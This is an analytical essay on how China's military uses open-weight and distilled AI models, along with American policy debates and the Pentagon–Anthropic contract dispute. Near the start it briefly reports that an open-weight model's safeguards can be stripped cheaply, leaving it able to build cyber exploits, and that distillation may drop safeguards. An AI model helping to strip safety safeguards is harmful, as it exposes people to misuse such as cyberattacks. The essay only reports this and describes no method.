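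A tender that names Qwen does not prove that Alibaba is working with the Chinese military, though Alibaba may be doing so. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models for customer support, and it told the committees' investigators that it had never paid a Chinese model developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. The PLA can use Qwen on the same terms.

In their foreword, the chairmen say they are particularly worried about Zhipu. They cite an American AI developer's finding that the company's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. They add that anyone can remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. These findings concern what the PLA could do with the model.

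### Learning from closed American models

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their leading models, but others can still train smaller models on their outputs, a technique called distillation. Distillation is common and often legitimate. The dispute is about distilling a company's model without its permission.

On July 31, 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on the subject. AsiaOne carried it the next day as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Cheung had analyzed over 60 of the papers. Reuters checked the literature and found about two dozen more cases with military links.

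In one paper, researchers from PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyberwarfare unit in Beijing, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize military source code. They then used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run inside military networks because, they said, outside models were unsuitable for classified information. It is odd, then, that they gave GPT-3.5 sensitive code, though perhaps that code was not classified. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that monitors and moderates social media.

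Cheung argues that Chinese military scientists are systematically capturing the reasoning steps of Western models, which are much harder to develop than correct answers. The two examples support this only weakly, because GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were small or old models by 2025, and summarizing code or labeling posts involves little of the reasoning that makes frontier models valuable. Other papers in the review may be better evidence.

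The total of 80 also includes ordinary engineering. A 2024 paper from the National University of Defense Technology describes shrinking an image-processing model so that a drone can analyze video after losing communications. Academy of Military Science researchers did similar work on target recognition in simulated maritime operations. Both projects are militarily relevant, but Reuters does not report that either team used an American model, so they should not count as evidence of copying from OpenAI or Anthropic.

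Anthropic responded that it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China or to firms under Beijing's control, and that it monitors for violations. It also warned that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards. OpenAI, the PLA and China's foreign ministry did not reply to Reuters. Beijing has rejected the wider American accusations as "hegemonism" and says American companies do the same. Moonshot AI denied the Trump administration's claim that it had used distillation to build its Kimi K3 model.

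The PLA may also benefit from distillation it did not do itself. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale (Stan 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The six include the developers of all four model families in the PLA's May notice. If the agencies are right, a PLA unit that installs one of these models gets some of the benefit of American research without opening an account with an American company.

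An American developer has more control over who trains on its model's answers than Meta had over who used Llama, because it can close suspicious accounts and block users. But it cannot recover answers that somebody has already saved, and it has no control over a Chinese open-weight model trained on them.

### Evidence of systems in use

A few reports describe activity beyond papers and tenders. A senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang aircraft design institute, who helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research. This is use by a defense firm, but for engineers' office work. In February 2025 NORINCO unveiled the P60, a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can reportedly carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometers an hour. The P60 is a stage beyond a paper, though many vehicles displayed at arms shows never reach a military unit.

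Jamestown also reports that some pilots of DeepSeek-based systems are underway. These may involve more routine work than the literature suggests. Chinese police are trying the same models, and Jamestown reports that officers mostly use DeepSeek to draft documents, although the literature describes crowd analysis and the prediction of unrest.

Analysts sometimes claim more than this evidence supports. ETO's article states that its findings "show that the PLA is deploying those models", but its evidence consists of requests for proposals. The article acknowledges elsewhere that such documents do not support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. The public evidence for ChatBIT is still only a paper, and the evidence for the DeepSeek cyber range is only a tender. No combat unit is known to rely on either.

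The PLA may well have fielded systems that outsiders cannot see, and it would have good reason to keep them secret. A model running on a closed network sends no data back to its developer, so even DeepSeek and Alibaba might not know which units were using their models.

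## How American analysts use the Chinese case

Outsiders do not know how much AI the PLA has fielded, but American writers still cite China when they argue about how the Pentagon should acquire AI. The common argument is that China moves civilian AI into its military better than the United States does, that military-civil fusion makes this possible, and that the United States should therefore change how it acquires AI. Few authors defend all three claims at length, and some who give evidence for one would reject another.

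### Is China better at it?

Anthropic has stated the case for a Chinese advantage unusually plainly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that if the United States and China had equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent, capital and focus to military uses. In May 2026 the company added that a government controlling a new model could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, quotes and rejects both statements in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), an issue of his newsletter ChinAI.

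Part of Ding's evidence comes from his own April 2025 paper, forthcoming in *Security Studies*. It compares how much the defense and commercial economies actually share in China and the United States, regardless of what their governments have announced, through four channels: research, technology and know-how, facilities, and finance. Ding finds that China "lags significantly behind" the United States in using common technologies, facilities and personnel efficiently. He also criticizes unsupported Chinese estimates of integration. This warning is useful because American work often repeats such estimates, and the 2 percent figure for private companies in defense work may be one of them.

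Ding also cites evidence that new technology spreads slowly. China has strong cloud computing companies, but its businesses adopt cloud services at half the American rate. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics.

His four channels may miss some of what is special about AI. They describe a whole defense economy, including shipyards and aircraft plants, so China could lag overall and still do well in software, where a small company needs less capital and fewer permits. They also fit open-weight models poorly. A PLA laboratory that downloads Qwen shares no facility with Alibaba and pays it nothing, so a measure of shared resources would capture little of the transfer. A country can also use its common resources inefficiently and still get a lot of military AI by spending heavily on it.

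Ding discusses the possibility of very fast AI progress only briefly, as one reader of the newsletter objected. His example is a software product that OpenAI built without any manually written code. The three engineers on the project still had to reorganize their work, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". He thinks a whole military would find such changes much harder. He is probably right, but spending Fridays on cleanup is a small disruption compared with rewiring a factory, and AI that writes software can do some of the work of installing AI.

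The Pentagon's networks offer better evidence against a Chinese lead. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief said in September 2026 that 90 percent of its classified AI workload had left Anthropic, six months after the order to remove the company's products. The Pentagon had evidently put the company's models to serious use if it needed that long to remove them. No comparable public evidence exists about the PLA, although it also discloses much less.

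### Is the policy the reason?

McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether military-civil fusion or the general growth of Chinese technology had brought new suppliers into defense work. Kania told Congress in 2023 that the policy was unlikely to achieve the seamless integration its leaders wanted, but she still called it a "critical enabler." In *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?*, Liao and Arostegui (2026) treat slow purchasing as a problem the PLA has yet to solve.

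Open tenders and subsidies plausibly help a small company win a contract to install DeepSeek on a military network, but they do much less to explain why DeepSeek is good. ETO notes that commercial laboratories, not the government, are developing China's most capable models. If a strong commercial industry is the main cause of China's progress in military AI, the United States already has the most important ingredient and little reason to copy military-civil fusion.

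### Faster prototyping and closer partnerships

Three CSET researchers, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, drew a different lesson in *China's AI Arsenal* (Foreign Affairs, March 2026). They argue that the PLA's short deadlines and small budgets allow many cheap experiments, and that the PLA will learn from these even when some of the systems fail. That would keep the gap between the two militaries narrow. They therefore want Washington to build prototypes faster and scale up the ones that work.

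The American analysts credit the United States with advantages in computing power, technical talent and operational experience, and do not say that China is ahead. They point out that the PLA lacks much of the data that military AI needs, such as the electronic signatures of radars. The PLA is following the United States to the extent that several of the Chinese requests they read resemble American programs, including the Replicator plan for thousands of cheap drones and a Pentagon project to connect the command networks of all the services.

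The article says that the PLA "is delivering", but procurement requests can't establish that. The claim also fits poorly with Probasco and McFaul's own suspicion, published a month earlier, that the buyers expected little from each project.

Their most practical proposal depends less on China and would be sensible even if the PLA had no AI. They want the Pentagon to hire engineers and data scientists from the frontier laboratories, as well as buying software licenses. They think faster purchasing will not be enough, because officers need to learn when an AI tool is likely to be wrong, and the tools need to become more reliable and secure.

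### Keeping American chips from the PLA

CSET analysts also use the procurement records to argue for export controls. According to ETO, American computing hardware reaches the PLA in two ways. The PLA seeks the chips directly, in hundreds of requests between 2023 and 2026, and it adopts Chinese models that developers trained on American chips. One request, from July 2024, was for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier able to provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 processors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, but the requests show that some PLA units want to use them.

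In *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) calls the export controls a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon time. He reports that Huawei will make only about 750,000 of its newest AI chips this year, which together provide less than 1 percent of the computing capacity its American competitors produce. He accepts that smuggling is widespread and that many uses of computer vision do not need advanced chips.

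The case for controls is weaker when it rests on blocking direct purchases, because a laboratory that wants 16 H100s, enough to fill two ordinary AI servers, can probably get them from a smuggler. Controls are more likely to matter by slowing the Chinese developers whose models the PLA adopts. The PLA could still go back to American open-weight models such as Llama, which ChatBIT's developers used, and it can keep any Chinese model it has already downloaded.

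Ding makes the best argument against the controls. If AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, a short delay matters little and the controls' drawbacks matter more. They may speed up China's independent chip industry and shift supply chains beyond Washington's reach. Bresnick replies that Beijing decided on self-sufficiency over a decade ago and will pursue it whatever Washington does. This reply is more persuasive about Beijing than about Chinese companies. Officials recently had to tell data center operators to buy more than half their chips from domestic producers, which suggests that many would rather buy Nvidia's. Controls would push those customers toward Huawei. The dispute is therefore largely about how soon AI will change the military balance, which analysts cannot determine from procurement records.

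The CSET researchers are more cautious about universities and warn against blanket restrictions on research. In comments to The Wall Street Journal that CSET summarized, Bresnick described a difficult choice between more American investment, wider sanctions on Chinese institutions and some continued cooperation. A blanket ban could cut off a whole university because one professor had a PLA contract. A short blacklist can miss universities with such contracts, several of which were absent from the Australian tracker.

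### Firms that cannot refuse

Another argument is that China gains speed because its companies have to do what the military wants. Pei-Shiue Hsieh, of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, makes this argument in ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, saying that non-democratic governments have an "asymmetric advantage" in military AI because ethical objections from companies do not restrain them. He compares this to the treaty that barred the United States from having intermediate-range missiles while China, which had not signed it, built up its own.

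The comparison is weak because the treaty bound the whole American government, whereas a company's contract terms cover only its own product. Hsieh's scenario also depends on a chain reaction in which most of Silicon Valley leaves defense work, but The Republic reported that Google, OpenAI and xAI all accepted the Pentagon's terms when Anthropic did not. More than 550 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, but their employers agreed to the terms anyway.

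Critics reply that coercion damages the partnerships a military needs. Ding has said that forcing companies into military work may transfer technology quickly but destroys trust. He has also said that the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic copied the worst aspects of military-civil fusion. Kania and Laskai made a similar point about China's arms industry. The argument is reasonable, though nobody has yet shown that American AI companies have become less willing to work with the Pentagon.

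### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two limits, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". The rest of this account comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth decided in January 2026 that the Pentagon's AI contracts must permit "any lawful use". A three-day ultimatum to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed on February 24, and Anthropic refused two days later. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on March 3. Three days later the department's chief information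 officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

The Pentagon argues that elected and appointed officials, constrained by law, should decide how the military uses its tools. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. Breaking Defense reported that he wanted safeguards "tuned for military applications". On autonomy, he gave the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that might leave less than 90 seconds for a response, too little for much human decision-making (Finviz). He was also alarmed by the department's dependence on one company. Fortune (2026) reports that after the January raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked the contractor Palantir about the use of its AI.

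Anthropic bases its case on what the technology can do safely. Amodei wrote that frontier models were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He also argued that AI can combine harmless-looking public data, such as location records and browsing history, into a detailed picture of any American's life, according to Fortune. DW reported that he accepted the government's role in making military decisions but wanted exceptions in what he called "a narrow set of cases".

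The Pentagon and Anthropic sounded closer on surveillance than they were. A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance, but Michael complained that Anthropic would not let the department collect public information on people in bulk. Much of that collection may be lawful, so a promise to obey the law would not have given Anthropic the protection it wanted. The Pentagon also had reason to worry about a supplier that could interpret a vague word like "surveillance" during an operation.

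The CSET researchers objected to the breakdown because they think the military needs the frontier laboratories' help. *China's AI Arsenal* contrasts the PLA's efforts to draw in civilian technology with Washington's decision to exclude Anthropic, a leading AI company. The paper does not say that Anthropic's two limits were right, and a reader could share the researchers' concern but still blame Anthropic for the breakdown.

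The appeals court majority found that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorized national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling makes the rules less certain for every contractor. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those that have shown no hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

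The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. No decision had been reported by early December. The August ruling in California concerned a separate designation, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it.

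The 180 days ran out at the start of September with the move unfinished, although the lawsuits may have slowed it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also describes the first deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. Anthropic's refusal therefore meant months of work for the Pentagon and the loss of access to a leading model, but the military still had frontier AI.

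### The view from China

Chinese commentators enjoyed the dispute, partly because Anthropic had been among the strongest American supporters of restrictions on China. More seriously, according to the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, Chinese analysts turned American warnings about state compulsion against the US, asking why anyone should trust American AI if Washington can compel access to it too. *Beijing Review*, a state magazine, said the real danger was government control.

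This criticism is self-interested but partly right. Fortune reported that during the negotiations, American officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that could have given the military wider authority over Anthropic's products. Amodei said this contradicted another threat, which treated Claude as a security risk, because using the act would treat it as essential. The United States had a law it could threaten to use, whereas Kania and Laskai had found no Chinese law that made participation in military-civil fusion compulsory.

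The parallel fails because the Pentagon then stopped buying Claude and penalized its developer instead of taking control of the model. The company sued, winning in one court and losing in another, while criticizing the government in public. Chinese developers have much less room to challenge their government this way, which some Chinese commentators presented as a strength of their system. ChinaTalk describes a common view that China settled the question of company limits on military use years ago, because its AI companies never expected to set them.

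### Building or buying

If a supplier can refuse, the government might prefer to build its own AI. China is only a partial precedent for this. Its state research institutes, including those of CETC and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, can work on a PLA project for years without worrying about a commercial market, but they mostly adapt models and build systems around them. China still depends on commercial laboratories for the underlying models, which are expensive to develop. ChatBIT began with Meta's model, and PLA units now ask for DeepSeek and Qwen.

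The Chinese case therefore gives little support for an American government laboratory that trains frontier models from scratch, and more for government teams that prepare military data, adapt models and test them. CSET's proposal to bring in engineers from the laboratories could deepen the dependence that alarmed Michael, and such teams would also reduce that risk.

The PLA does have one advantage as a customer, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that it runs on its own servers. The Pentagon could get the same security from an open-weight model, but it would probably have to accept a weaker one, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Buying from several American companies is easier, and it worked reasonably well against Anthropic's refusal because competitors were ready to take over. This protection would fail if all the companies refused the same use, and a government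 team with its own model would then be much more valuable.
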